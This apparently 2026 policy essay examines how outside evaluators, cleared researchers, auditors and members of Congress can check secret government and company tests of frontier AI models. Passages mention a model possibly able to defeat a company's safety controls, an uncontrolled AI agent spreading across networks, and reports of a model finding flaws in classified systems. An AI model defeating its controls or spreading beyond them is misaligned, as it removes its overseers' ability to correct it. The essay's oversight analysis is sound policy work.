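The institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for the British think tank RUSI. In May 2024, the institute reported on five models under colour names so that readers could not identify them. It has named the models in some other results, including those from tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 that it ran with its American counterpart in late 2024. Vetted staff can therefore publish findings about named models, as CAISI's staff did before June. But the government decides what to release, and nobody outside it can require it to disclose the rest.

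### METR at Anthropic

METR, the nonprofit that analysed the Hugging Face break-in, works under a company's confidentiality rather than the government's. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic said it could not itself publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing power and training. It would let evaluators see the evidence and tell the public their conclusions.

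METR had already worked on several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year. Access like an employee's should let METR's staff see the information behind such reports and notice what the company left out.

Readers cannot fully check an evaluator's conclusion if part of the evidence stays confidential. They can judge it better if the evaluator is free to tell them that something important is missing and why the company withheld it. The missing evidence would then be what Pozen calls a shallow secret. A cleared panel on AI should also be free to say publicly when officials have removed something important, and whether the missing part supports the official account.

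Evaluators need no security clearance to see a company's own unclassified information. The National Research Council observed in its 1996 study that people could often sign a company's nondisclosure agreement more easily than they could get a government clearance. A foreign researcher whom the NSA would never admit may therefore be able to inspect a model at the company, though not the NSA's findings about it.

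### The accord's auditors

Six AI companies will soon have to choose their own outside auditors or evaluators. On 29 September their leaders and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for controls on a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, an internal team to check those controls, and an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work. A committee of independent board members would receive the reports and make sure problems get fixed.

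*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have until 31 December to hire the auditors. They must also have minimum standards for their technical controls in place by 31 January, and they aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. They have set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

The reported terms do not require the auditors to hold security clearances. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence means, or how to handle conflicts of interest. The auditors would not ordinarily need clearances, because they will examine a company's controls over its own models, and the company can show them its own information.

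An auditor would need a security clearance, however, to see a model's result on the government's classified benchmark. Without it, the auditor might report that a company's controls were working well while the NSA had evidence that the model could defeat them. This might not matter much for a narrow audit of paperwork, but it matters if the public treats the audit as a judgment that the model is safe.

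The public will also learn little from the audits unless the companies choose to publish them, because under the accord the auditors report to the board committee. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. Under these terms, the auditors are more like advisers to the company's directors than representatives of anyone outside the company.

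### The risk of capture

People who want decisions made in public worry that outsiders will gradually adopt insiders' views. An evaluator who needs a company's permission to return next year has a reason to soften a finding. A professor with a clearance may enjoy being one of the few who know, and may hesitate to annoy the agency that granted it. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's evaluator scheme will create meaningful oversight.

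More than 100 researchers, practitioners and leaders of organisations proposed safeguards in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose the terms of their access. They say no AI company should own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make its payment depend on what it finds. They also want companies to let in several evaluators with different expertise and encourage them to report where they disagree.

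These conditions are stricter than the ones the companies have accepted. Anthropic requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. One of the evaluators it named is Accenture, a consultancy with hundreds of thousands of employees that entered a large business partnership with Anthropic in December 2025. Accenture could easily survive losing Anthropic's business, so it is hardly dependent, but it seems to have the kind of commercial relationship that the letter's signatories wanted to exclude.

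Desai describes a subtler danger, that auditors might audit controls they helped design, or accept a scope so narrow that a favourable report misleads people about what it left out. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from formal qualifications for auditors, but both problems are also familiar in financial auditing.

There are partial remedies. Meta funds its Oversight Board, which reviews its decisions about users' posts, through a separate trust, so that the company cannot stop paying after a ruling it dislikes. In *Tying Tech to the Mast*, Nossel (2026) draws on her experience as a member of that board to assess what AI oversight would require. The 1996 committee was protected in a different way. Congress ordered the study, and the law required the agencies to cooperate. The Defense Department helped pay for it, but the National Research Council, not the department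 or the NSA, chose the people who would judge their policy.

Outsiders with clearances can remain critical. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, has criticized surveillance, and the 1996 committee criticized export controls. But both had the backing of Congress. METR needs Anthropic's permission to enter the building, and an AI company that disliked METR's reports could invite someone else.

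### The risk of leaks

Officials and companies have the opposite worry, that each additional person may leak a secret or let someone steal it. Suppose each person who knows a secret has an independent chance *p* of leaking it in a given year. With *n* people, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a thousand and 100 people know, the chance is about 9.5%, and ten more people raise it to 10.4%. If only five people know, the chance is 0.5%, and ten more raise it to 1.5%.

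The ten outsiders add about one percentage point to the risk of a leak in both cases, so the fact that many people already know the secret is a poor argument for admitting them. The damage a leak would do matters more. A one-point risk is easy to accept for a benchmark score, but it might not be for a working attack on the encryption that protects banks, even if the outsiders were excellent.

The assumption that outsiders are as careful as insiders may also be too optimistic, because a small research group seldom has the computer security of a large AI company. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that outsiders who can see the probabilities a model assigns to its words may be able to work out details of its size and design, and that evaluators who visit several companies may unintentionally carry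 one company's methods to another. The paper describes leaks of company secrets as unlikely and says companies can probably manage the risk with measures such as temporary accounts, reading rooms on the premises, staff screening and records of which files people open.

Its main proposal is a scale with three levels of access. At the lowest level, outsiders can question a model and read its answers but learn little about how the company made it. At the middle level, they get substantial information and a limited view of the model's internal workings. At the highest, they get comprehensive information and can inspect and retrain the model. Charnock and colleagues suggest the lowest level for a minor update and the highest when a model's abilities have jumped or a decision to release it depends on the result. Testers also need enough time. The UK institute and the evaluation group Apollo Research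 each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is too short to design many new experiments and repeat them.

Hurel and colleagues divide access more finely, into six kinds that range from asking a model questions to entering the computing systems that run it. They rate each kind against seven security risks, such as theft of the model, stolen passwords and access that continues after the work has ended. They also match the risks with protective measures and say whether the developer or the evaluator should take them. The study drew on 39 experts, including people from AI companies, and Google supported it. It covers only private evaluators, not government regulators.

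Both schemes cover what outsiders may see. They would also need a scale for what outsiders may say afterwards, because an evaluator with the highest access but no right to publish is of little use to Cole.

A graded scheme would let officials avoid an all-or-nothing choice over Tern 5. Most members of a cleared panel could read the score, the threshold and a summary of the tasks to check whether officials had applied their own rule. One or two could visit a secure government room to confirm that the attack on the hospital software was genuine, and the rest would not need to learn how the attack worked.

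## Who can get a clearance, and who cannot

Clearing more AI researchers would let more people see the results of secret tests, and the United States already clears so many people that a few hundred more would hardly strain the system. But a clearance takes months, an agency or contractor has to sponsor the researcher first, and many of the people in America who know most about AI are not citizens.

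### The number of people with clearances

ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020) counted 4,243,937 people eligible for classified information on 1 October 2019, about 1.4 million of them at Top Secret. Just over a million of those eligible were contractors' employees or consultants. Only 2,949,756 of the total had access. The others had passed the checks but had not yet been briefed on anything classified.

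The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a later count in *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025). GAO put the total at about 5.4 million people on 1 October 2022, or roughly one American adult in 50. Around 5 million of them worked for the Defense Department or its contractors. GAO's count is broader than ODNI's because it includes people eligible for sensitive posts that may involve no classified information, so growth doesn't explain all of the difference.

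Both numbers are approximate. GAO checked 305 of the statistics that officials use to oversee the clearance process and found 63% of them inaccurate or incomplete. Agencies have to enter their number of cleared people in two places, and five of the seven agencies GAO examined had entered a different number in each.

Nobody publishes how many people with clearances understand AI, and very few of the 5.4 million who hold one would have a need to know the results of an AI test. Still, the figures show that the capacity to process clearances is not the main obstacle. Agencies approved 964,138 clearances in the 2019 fiscal year, including renewals, so clearing 200 AI researchers would have added about 0.02 percent.

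### The wait

A university researcher would normally get a clearance through the process for contractors' staff, which is slow. The latest averages from DCSA, the agency that runs most background checks, are 197 days for Secret and 243 for Top Secret, according to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site that also reports on clearances. For a Secret clearance, investigators take 59 days, and officials then take 117 to decide.

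The figures for the whole government look much better. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) projected that, from April to June 2026, cases would average 82 days in the category that includes Secret clearances and 146 days in the one that includes Top Secret. These averages leave out the slowest tenth of cases. They also include many military recruits, which ClearanceJobs gives as one reason they differ so much from the contractor figures.

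| | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Average for contractors' staff | 197 days | 243 days |
| Government-wide average, without the slowest tenth | 82 days | 146 days |
| Government target | 40 days | 75 days |
| Preliminary decision that lets someone start work | 11 days | 24 days |

The government review of a new AI model lasts up to 30 days. Even if officials met their own target for processing clearances, a researcher who applied for a Secret clearance on the first day of a 30-day review would get it ten days after the review ended.

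Waiting times have fallen, and the government-wide figure for Top Secret clearances was 220 days in the summer of 2025. But DCSA's backlog has been growing again since January, partly because automatic monitoring of people who already have clearances keeps producing alerts that someone must investigate. GAO also found that a calculation error had understated official waiting times from 2020 to 2024, and that the official figures excluded up to 15 days that applicants spent filling in and correcting their forms.

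### The citizenship of AI researchers

Clearances are normally for citizens, and there is no good public figure for how many AI researchers in the United States are citizens. The most quoted figure comes from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, which found that 70% of leading AI researchers in the country were foreign-born or foreign-educated. The most common countries of origin were China (50 researchers) and India (14). The 70% figure doesn't measure citizenship, because it includes people who moved to America decades ago and became citizens, and could include an American who studied at Oxford.

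According to the National Security Policy Center (2026), international students earned nearly 60% of AI-related PhDs at American institutions in the last decade. An older report, summarised in CSET's *Despite recent obstacles, majority of international AI PhDs want to work*, found that more than 80% of international graduates stayed in the United States for at least five years.

These two figures allow a rough estimate of the share of researchers who are not citizens. Of every 100 people who finish an AI doctorate, about 60 are international students, and about 48 of those stay. If all 40 Americans stay too, 48 of the remaining 88, or 55%, were not citizens when they graduated. Some have become citizens since, but that normally takes five years of permanent residence, and people from India and China often wait years to become permanent residents. The share of non-citizens is therefore probably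 near half among younger researchers with doctorates and lower among senior ones. The share among company staff is even harder to estimate, because the big developers do not publish their employees' nationalities.

Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that leading Chinese-origin researchers already in the United States mostly stay, but that a growing number of talented researchers in China seem to be choosing not to come. This may make the American AI workforce easier to clear, but only by making it smaller.

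### A university team and a 30-day review

Suppose Cole, the university researcher without a clearance, wants to check the government's classified test of Tern 5, the invented model. He forms a team of six, half of them citizens, in line with the estimate above.

| Team member | Status | Access to a Secret result | Access to a Top Secret result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cole, who leads the team | American | Yes, once cleared | Yes, once cleared |
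| Doctoral student who used cannabis last year | American | Depends on the agency | Depends on the agency |
| Network specialist with parents in India | Naturalised American | Probably, after questions about family abroad | Probably, after more questions |
| Software engineer | British, permanent resident | Only under a narrow exception | No |
| Statistician | Indian, on a work visa | Only under a narrow exception | No |
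| Specialist in AI hacking | Chinese, on a student visa | Almost certainly not | No |

The team's first problem is finding a sponsor. The NSA could hire the members as consultants, or a cleared contractor could take them on for part of its own work. Either would have to want its test checked. Suppose Rivera's employer, which helps run the tests, agrees.

If the employer started the paperwork on 1 March, the three Americans could expect Secret clearances around 14 September, or Top Secret ones around 30 October. Officials decided on Tern 5 on 20 March and allowed its release from 20 April. By the time Cole could read the secret result, he could have been testing the public model for nearly five months. To be ready on the first day of the review, the team would have had to apply by 16 August of the previous year for Secret, or by 1 July for Top Secret, possibly before Tern had started training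 the model.

The team also needs somewhere to work, and the simplest option is a room at Rivera's employer, which already has the approvals. If the university wanted to keep the results on campus, it would need a facility clearance and approved storage and computers, or a SCIF if the results counted as compartmented intelligence. DCSA's future goal is to finish vetting 90% of organisations within 14 days of receiving a complete application, and the rest within 30. Even at that speed, vetting would take between half and all of the time available for the review.

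Congress has made it easier for universities and small contractors to do classified work without building expensive facilities of their own. Under a pilot programme described in a report from the Information Security Oversight Office, ISOO (2026), they can do Secret and Top Secret work on a service provider's systems. The people using those systems still need clearances.

At best, then, three of the six see the result about half a year late. They cannot discuss it with the other three, one of whom knows the most on the team about how AI models break into networks.

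### Bringing in experts during a crisis

The delay matters even more when the government wants outside help. The Institute for Law & AI studied whether officials could bring in AI experts within days or weeks if, for example, a hostile group used a leading model for cyberattacks or an uncontrolled AI agent spread across networks. Based on interviews with people in government, industry, universities and nonprofits, it concluded that most of the necessary experts worked outside government and that officials could not bring them in fast enough under existing procedures.

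Hiring alone routinely takes three to six months, even through the quicker legal routes. A Secret clearance usually takes several months, and a Top Secret one with access to compartmented intelligence takes at least six, often closer to a year or more. Someone who already has a clearance may still wait weeks or months for another agency to accept it. Some agencies overlook past drug use after a few years, while others tolerate almost none. The institute worries that this rules out or discourages people from places such as Silicon Valley.

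Financial conflicts of interest are another obstacle to joining the government. Many AI experts own shares or options in the companies they work for, and few would sell them for a few weeks of public service. Conflict-of-interest rules generally don't apply to contractors' employees, so hiring experts through a contractor avoids part of the problem.

The institute's most ambitious proposal is a national AI reserve corps. Its members would get clearances in advance, train together and keep their regular jobs until the government called them up. That would remove most of the wait. The proposal doesn't limit the corps to emergencies, so an agency could call up five reservists for a routine 30-day review.

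A reserve corps would be less useful to people who want the government's judgment challenged, because the government would choose and employ the reservists. The corps also would not help the three foreigners on Cole's team. The institute left non-citizens out of its study but acknowledged that they make up a significant part of the country's AI talent.

### Vetting foreign staff without excluding them

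Non-citizens can lose access to AI models even when nothing is classified. In June, an export-control directive made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by barring the company from giving them to any foreign national. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites reporting that officials had earlier considered keeping foreign staff at American AI companies away from frontier models altogether, but dropped the idea from the June order after the industry objected.

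Just Security proposes an alternative based on a practice that aircraft and chip makers have used for decades. Under American export law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Companies handle this with a technology control plan, which sets out who may see what and how the company will check.

At an AI company, the amount of vetting would depend on the damage an employee could do. For most foreign staff, the company would check only their immigration status and government watch lists. People who question unreleased models, or test them for hacking or weapons knowledge, would also answer questions about continuing contacts, travel and business ties abroad. The few who could copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or switch off its safeguards would face something close to a clearance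 investigation. The company would also record employees' questions to its internal models and the models' answers, since a model can produce controlled information that was never in any file.

California law gives job applicants the right to see certain reports about them, which may stop companies from using sensitive counterintelligence information. Just Security suggests that the government keep that information and send the company only a recommendation, but a rejected employee would then have little to argue against. Export rules also limit what companies can share with Chinese nationals. Some technology can go to citizens of partner countries without a licence, but there is no such exception for China, and under the stricter rules for military technology the policy is to refuse licences. Just Security expects that companies would have to keep Chinese staff out of some weapons-related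 tests.

This is much better than a ban because it considers what a person has done and whom they know, as well as which passport they hold. But it applies only to companies' information. The Chinese specialist on Cole's team might be able to test an unreleased model at a developer's office, if invited, but still could not read the NSA's results.

### The large developers' cleared staff

OpenAI has staff to handle the problems that Cole's team would face. Its job advertisement, *Personnel Security Specialist*, describes a team that gets employees the clearances they need for classified government work. The specialist would handle requests for access to compartmented intelligence and special access programs, arrange visits to classified sites and manage a "high-volume" queue of cases. Applicants must already have Top Secret eligibility and current access to compartmented intelligence. The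 salary is $126,000 to $175,000 plus shares.

The big companies also employ people who used to run the agencies. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation which found that OpenAI had hired from the CIA, and that Anthropic had recruited from the intelligence agencies for jobs that involve monitoring its staff. OpenAI's board includes Paul Nakasone, a former director of the NSA, and its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, who was twice deputy director of the CIA.

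The companies hired these people largely to keep out foreign spies, who are a real problem for them. A retired NSA director also has no automatic right to see the agency's current files. But unlike Cole, someone who has spent a career in the system knows how to get a sponsorship request approved and whom to call when it stalls.

### Whether secret review favours large firms

Critics of the White House framework argue that secrecy helps the companies that are already ahead. Secrecy gives these companies two advantages, which need different remedies.

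One advantage of having read the framework is that a company can prepare for a review while it is still building a model. A company that hasn't read it must guess at the rules. The Next Web suggests that briefing the excluded developers would resolve most of this complaint. Publishing the framework would resolve more of it, and nobody would need a clearance to read it.

The other advantage, which would remain even after publication, is being able to read the classified part of a decision. In the invented review of Tern 5, the company had until 30 March to appeal, but only its cleared staff could read the full reasoning. If Tern is a 40-person start-up with no cleared staff, it has to appeal against reasons it cannot read, and an employee who applied for a clearance on the day of the decision would get it around October. OpenAI could send a cleared employee the same afternoon. Being prepared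 also costs a small company more relative to its size. One security specialist would be one salary in 41 for Tern, but a trivial expense for OpenAI.

The framework does not cover open models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports a view that this could help companies trying to catch up, since they face fewer obstacles. A leading company that uses its newest model for research could lose up to a month of that work during the review, while officials limit its employees' access to the model.

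Critics usually make the claim that secrecy hurts small developers too broadly. Nobody has yet shown that a small developer lost customers or investors because of the secrecy, and some may gain from being left out. The claim is strongest for a small company with a closed model near the secret threshold, which can face the full review without the staff to understand it. Officials could remove much of that disadvantage by sponsoring clearances for two or three people at every such company before its first review.

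### Interim clearances, exceptions and briefings

Defenders of the present system can point out that the law already provides quicker or narrower ways in.

Agencies can grant an interim clearance after a first look at someone's records, while the full investigation continues. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) estimates that about 80% of people going through government vetting start work based on some kind of preliminary decision, though starting work does not always bring access to classified information. If Cole and his two American colleagues got interim clearances as quickly as the government-wide averages, they would have 19 days of a 30-day review left with Secret clearances, but only six with Top Secret. Experts told the Institute for Law & AI that an interim clearance can save several months, but some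 agencies restrict it so heavily that it is of little use.

The exception for non-citizens would probably not apply to Cole's team. A contractor can use it only if no suitable citizen is readily available, and the team has three Americans with related skills. A smaller team made up entirely of foreign experts might have a better case for seeing a Secret result.

One-time briefings are the fastest option. In April 2013 the FBI gave scores of bank executives temporary clearances and told them who was attacking their websites, using a secure video link to more than 40 of its offices. Officials who delayed an AI model could do the same, perhaps by briefing a dozen researchers on their reasons. This would work well for passing on a conclusion. The bank executives mainly needed to know who the attackers were, and could then defend their systems.

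Checking a test in an afternoon is harder. Cole would want to read the tasks, look at the attempts the model failed, and run some of them again with different instructions, and he would probably think of his best questions on the second or third day. At a briefing he would hear what officials had chosen to tell him and then be obliged to keep it secret. If officials want outsiders to examine the test itself, they will have to choose and clear those people before anyone knows which model will be tested.

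## Whether members of Congress can stand in for the public

Most people will probably never read a classified AI test result, but their senators might. Defenders of secrecy argue that voters choose legislators, who examine the evidence for them and can restrain officials who misuse it. This works only if members of Congress get the evidence, understand it and are free to say something useful about it afterwards.

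### What members may see

Members of Congress do not go through a clearance investigation. Senators are entitled to classified information because of their office, according to *Senate Should Expand Capacity to Conduct Oversight Over Classified Programs*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO). The same is true of representatives, the President and federal judges.

Some legislators have wanted to change this. The Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2011) described several proposals from the late 1980s and one from 2006 that would have covered only two House panels. Supporters hoped that vetting would reduce leaks and make agencies more willing to share information. Opponents worried about Congress's independence if an executive agency investigated its members or decided on their clearances. That worry seems justified,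 because an agency that could refuse a clearance to its harshest critic in Congress would face much weaker scrutiny.

Representatives must take an oath, once in each two-year Congress, not to disclose classified information without the House's authority. Senators take no such oath, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026).

Members still need a reason to see a particular secret, and it usually comes from a committee seat. Extracts from a 2012 Air Force instruction, published by the Federation of American Scientists, show how the Pentagon applied this rule. New members automatically got access to compartmented intelligence, but the Pentagon's special access programs were more restricted. Members of the defence committees could see nearly all of them, while members of the intelligence committees could see only those that concerned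 intelligence. Other members needed the agreement of the Pentagon, which first consulted the defence committees' leaders. A few "waived" programs were so sensitive that officials briefed only a select group.

The instruction is 14 years old, and its details may have changed. But the NSA is part of the Defense Department, so if it put its AI benchmark in a special access program, most members of Congress might need the department's permission to assess the department's performance.

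Congress also limits its own members' access. If a representative who is not on the House Intelligence Committee asks for its files, the committee can show all of them, show some, give a briefing instead, or refuse. It also decides whether the representative may take notes or bring a cleared aide, and the executive branch can ask it to restrict access. The House Armed Services Committee has more permissive rules, which are meant to ensure access for any representative who asks.

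The President can limit notice of the most sensitive covert operations to the Gang of Eight, which consists of each party's leader in each chamber and its senior member on each intelligence committee. An AI test is not a covert operation, but by custom officials sometimes brief only the four intelligence committee leaders on other very sensitive intelligence, which might include a threshold that drew on a foreign source.

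The June order fragments congressional oversight further by dividing the testing work among the Treasury, Homeland Security and the NSA, which answer to different committees. A senator could oversee the Treasury's part without having any obvious claim to the NSA's results.

### Staff clearances

Members have little time to read, so on most subjects they depend on aides to read for them. Members get access to classified information by being elected, but their aides have to meet the same conditions as anyone else, and both chambers limit how many aides can hold clearances.

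| | Senator's office | Representative's office |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared aides | Two, or three if the senator sits on certain security-related panels | Two |
| Aides who may see compartmented intelligence | One, since 2021 | None |
| Exceptions | A party leader can waive the limit on numbers | None for aides shared with a committee |

The Senate's rule on compartmented intelligence used to be as strict as the House's. According to figures from Senator Chris Murphy, who campaigned to change the rule, about 280 Senate staff had this access, but they worked for committees, and only 37 of the 100 senators could call on one (Bloomberg Government, *Classified Access Opposed by McConnell Gets Renewed Senate Push*). Senate leaders changed the rule in 2021. House members still don't have the same arrangement, although even members of the House Intelligence Committee had asked for it by then, as First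 Branch Forecast's *Senate Personal Offices Now Allowed a Staffer With TS/SCI Clearance* (2021) noted.

Senators may also borrow one cleared official from an executive agency. The official can provide expertise, but the senator would be taking advice from a colleague of the people under review.

House aides cannot get interim clearances either, and how long they wait for full ones does not seem to be public. If the wait matches the government-wide average of 146 days for Top Secret, an aide who applied on 3 January, when a new representative takes office, could start reading classified material on 29 May, about a fifth of the way through the representative's term.

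The shortage of cleared aides matters most on technical subjects. Suppose a representative who used to sell insurance gets permission to read the classified annex on Tern 5. She learns that the model completed 31 of 50 tasks, above the threshold of 25, but she doesn't have the background to judge the test itself. A cleared aide with a computing degree would know to ask whether 25 was a sensible threshold, whether the practice networks resembled a real hospital's, and how many hints the testers gave.

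If the annex is only Secret or Top Secret, one of her two cleared aides can read it with her, provided the agency agrees that the aide needs to see it. If the NSA marks it as compartmented intelligence, she has to read it without them. In either case she cannot call Cole for help, whereas she could send the text of a tax bill to any economist in the country.

Committee staff can fill part of the gap because they may hold higher clearances, and some GAO auditors are cleared too. But committee staff work for the committee, and its chair decides which of their jobs require a clearance. A representative who suspects that the chair is too close to the NSA would want advice from someone else.

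### What Congress heard in 2026

In April, OpenAI and Anthropic gave separate classified briefings to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee. The briefings covered the companies' new models, what the models meant for the security of critical infrastructure, and a White House memo accusing China of copying American AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. OpenAI said it had briefed several House and Senate committees the same week.

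Around that time, committee members attended another briefing, on models with their safeguards disabled. They saw how such a model could help with a school shooting or a bombing. Representative August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, called it "very scary". Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican who chairs the cybersecurity subcommittee, was struck by how much of this was readily available to anyone, and said that "Congress is light years behind".

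On 13 May Anthropic demonstrated Mythos to the committee behind closed doors. An aide told Government Executive that it was one of the first live demonstrations for Congress, and that members watched the model find and reason about software flaws (*House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool*, 2026). Members asked which agencies were using it and whether Anthropic's legal dispute with the Pentagon was interfering.

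Several of the members with the most reason to attend the closed briefing missed it. CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic's Mythos* reported that Ogles could not attend, and neither could Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, or Delia Ramirez, the senior Democrat on Ogles's subcommittee. Staff were due to tell Ramirez about it. Committee Democrats were asking for a classified briefing from Anthropic, which suggests that the demonstration had left some of their questions unanswered.

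The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee had a better source. Vice chairman Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, told Politico that NSA director General Joshua Rudd had briefed him and the Republican chairman, Tom Cotton, on Mythos. Warner gave no details at the time. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said only that it would be "insane" for the spy agencies not to get advanced models early.

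Tech Policy Press' *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* records that in the first week of June, the subcommittee's chair opened a public hearing by listing months of roundtables, hearings and briefings with AI laboratories. Congress had been paying attention to the subject, and the laboratories had been willing to talk to members.

But every briefing on Mythos and OpenAI's model except Rudd's came from the company that made the model, and a company chooses what to demonstrate. The briefings also came before the classified benchmark, which officials had until August to build. They show that members could get a meeting with Anthropic, but not that members could check the government's test of its model.

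The defenders of secrecy are right about access for the leaders of the intelligence committees, who can probably see whatever they insist on seeing. Most of the other 500 or so members of Congress are legally eligible to see classified AI results but would need permission from a committee chair, an agency or both. A voter whose representative sits on the agriculture committee, for example, therefore has to rely on other people's representatives to see the results.

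### The 2002 Iraq estimate

Members who have access don't always use it. In October 2002, before the Senate voted 77 to 23 to authorise war with Iraq, the intelligence agencies sent Congress a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which was more than 90 pages long. Any senator could read it in a secure room. The Washington Post reported in 2004 that no more than six senators, and only a handful of representatives, had read beyond the five-page summary.

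The longer text described the agencies' disagreements in some detail. The Energy Department's specialists thought that aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were probably not for enriching uranium. The State Department's intelligence office did not find a compelling case that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Peter Zimmerman, a physicist who advised Democrats on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, did read the full estimate, and later recalled that the dissents stood out to him.

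The reported figure slightly understates senators' diligence, since many of them had heard oral briefings and they had only about ten days between the estimate's arrival and the vote. A senator who read every page might still have voted for the war, for reasons that had little to do with the tubes. But the episode shows that giving all 100 senators access to a secure room does not ensure that they know what is in it. A cleared aide like Zimmerman can read the whole document and point a busy senator to the pages that raise concerns.

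Fewer members of Congress would probably read an AI assessment than read the Iraq estimate, which was in ordinary prose and concerned the biggest vote of the year. A 30-day model review would produce tables of scores, and another review would follow a few weeks later.

Some members of Congress have technical training. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has a master's degree in artificial intelligence, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has a degree in computer science. A handful of members like these could examine a benchmark properly if the relevant committees let them in. The rest could learn to with help, but current clearance rules make help hardest to get for the most secret material. Congress's capacity to judge this material therefore depends more on legislators' staffing than on their intelligence. The House could improve that staffing by rewriting its own rule on aides, and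 it would not need the NSA's permission to do so.

### Warner's remark about Mythos

At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June, Warner said the head of the NSA, General Rudd, had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. Warner was arguing that the government should make testing compulsory before companies release such models.

If Warner's remark was literally true, it was among the most alarming public statements about AI, but nobody at the hearing could confirm or correct it. The Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026), the official hearing page, lists four witnesses at an open session: one from a technology trade association, two from conservative think tanks and one from AI Now, a research group critical of the industry. None spoke for the government. Senator Elizabeth Warren had complained about this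 three days earlier in a letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), saying that the committee needed to hear directly from Trump administration officials. The official page has no transcript, and the wording of Warner's remark comes from press reports.

Later that month, the Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reported a milder account from an unnamed official. The official said that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours in a joint test by Anthropic and the intelligence agencies, but that this did not mean it had been able to exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

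Finding a vulnerability is different from breaking in, and breaking in could itself mean several things. The testers might have started Mythos outside the network with no help, or inside it with a password and a map of the network. Shashank Joshi, who had quoted Warner in *The Economist*, wrote afterwards that it would be a mistake to take the remark literally, and that the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools under particular conditions. By then people online had turned the remark into a claim that the NSA had confirmed a breach. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* explained that this claim was false.

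Warner may have repeated Rudd's words exactly. Rudd may have been speaking loosely, or the unnamed official may have been playing the result down. The public could not tell which, and neither could most of the senators on the Banking Committee. The answer affects policy because a model that can get into nearly every classified network by itself is a strong argument for compulsory testing. The argument is weaker if the model helps skilled testers find flaws faster, since testers have wanted such tools for years.

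In June, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives signed a public letter asking the administration to lift its restrictions on Mythos. They wrote that the models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely good. Some of them worked for companies that wanted the models back, and they were not discussing classified networks. But they based their judgment on tools they had used themselves, so other people could test their claims.

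Officials could have cleared up much of the confusion in one sentence by saying whether Mythos had broken in or had only found possible ways in. That probably would not have helped an attacker more than Warner's version already had.

### The letters to the administration

Members who want information they can discuss openly usually have to ask for it in writing. They sent several such letters in 2026, first about the restrictions on Anthropic's models and later about the framework. One was Senator Budd's June letter about CAISI's reports.

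On 18 June, Obernolte, Lieu and two other representatives, the Democrat Sam Liccardo and the Republican Scott Franklin, sent the Commerce secretary 12 questions about the export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In the letter, published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026), they asked for the department's legal authority and the technical evaluations behind its decision, and asked who had carried out those evaluations. They asked whether other models, including open ones still in public use, had the same capability. They also asked whether the department had asked Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily before ordering it to act, and who would decide when to restore access.

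These are good questions, and writing them did not require classified information. The four representatives relied on public accounts and on conversations with experts they chose. They asked for a reply by 26 June and offered to hold a classified roundtable if necessary.

The department lifted the controls on 30 June. That ended the immediate problem but left the questions about standards open, and by August senators were asking similar ones. Any answer Commerce may have given the representatives in the meantime had not settled the matter for the senators.

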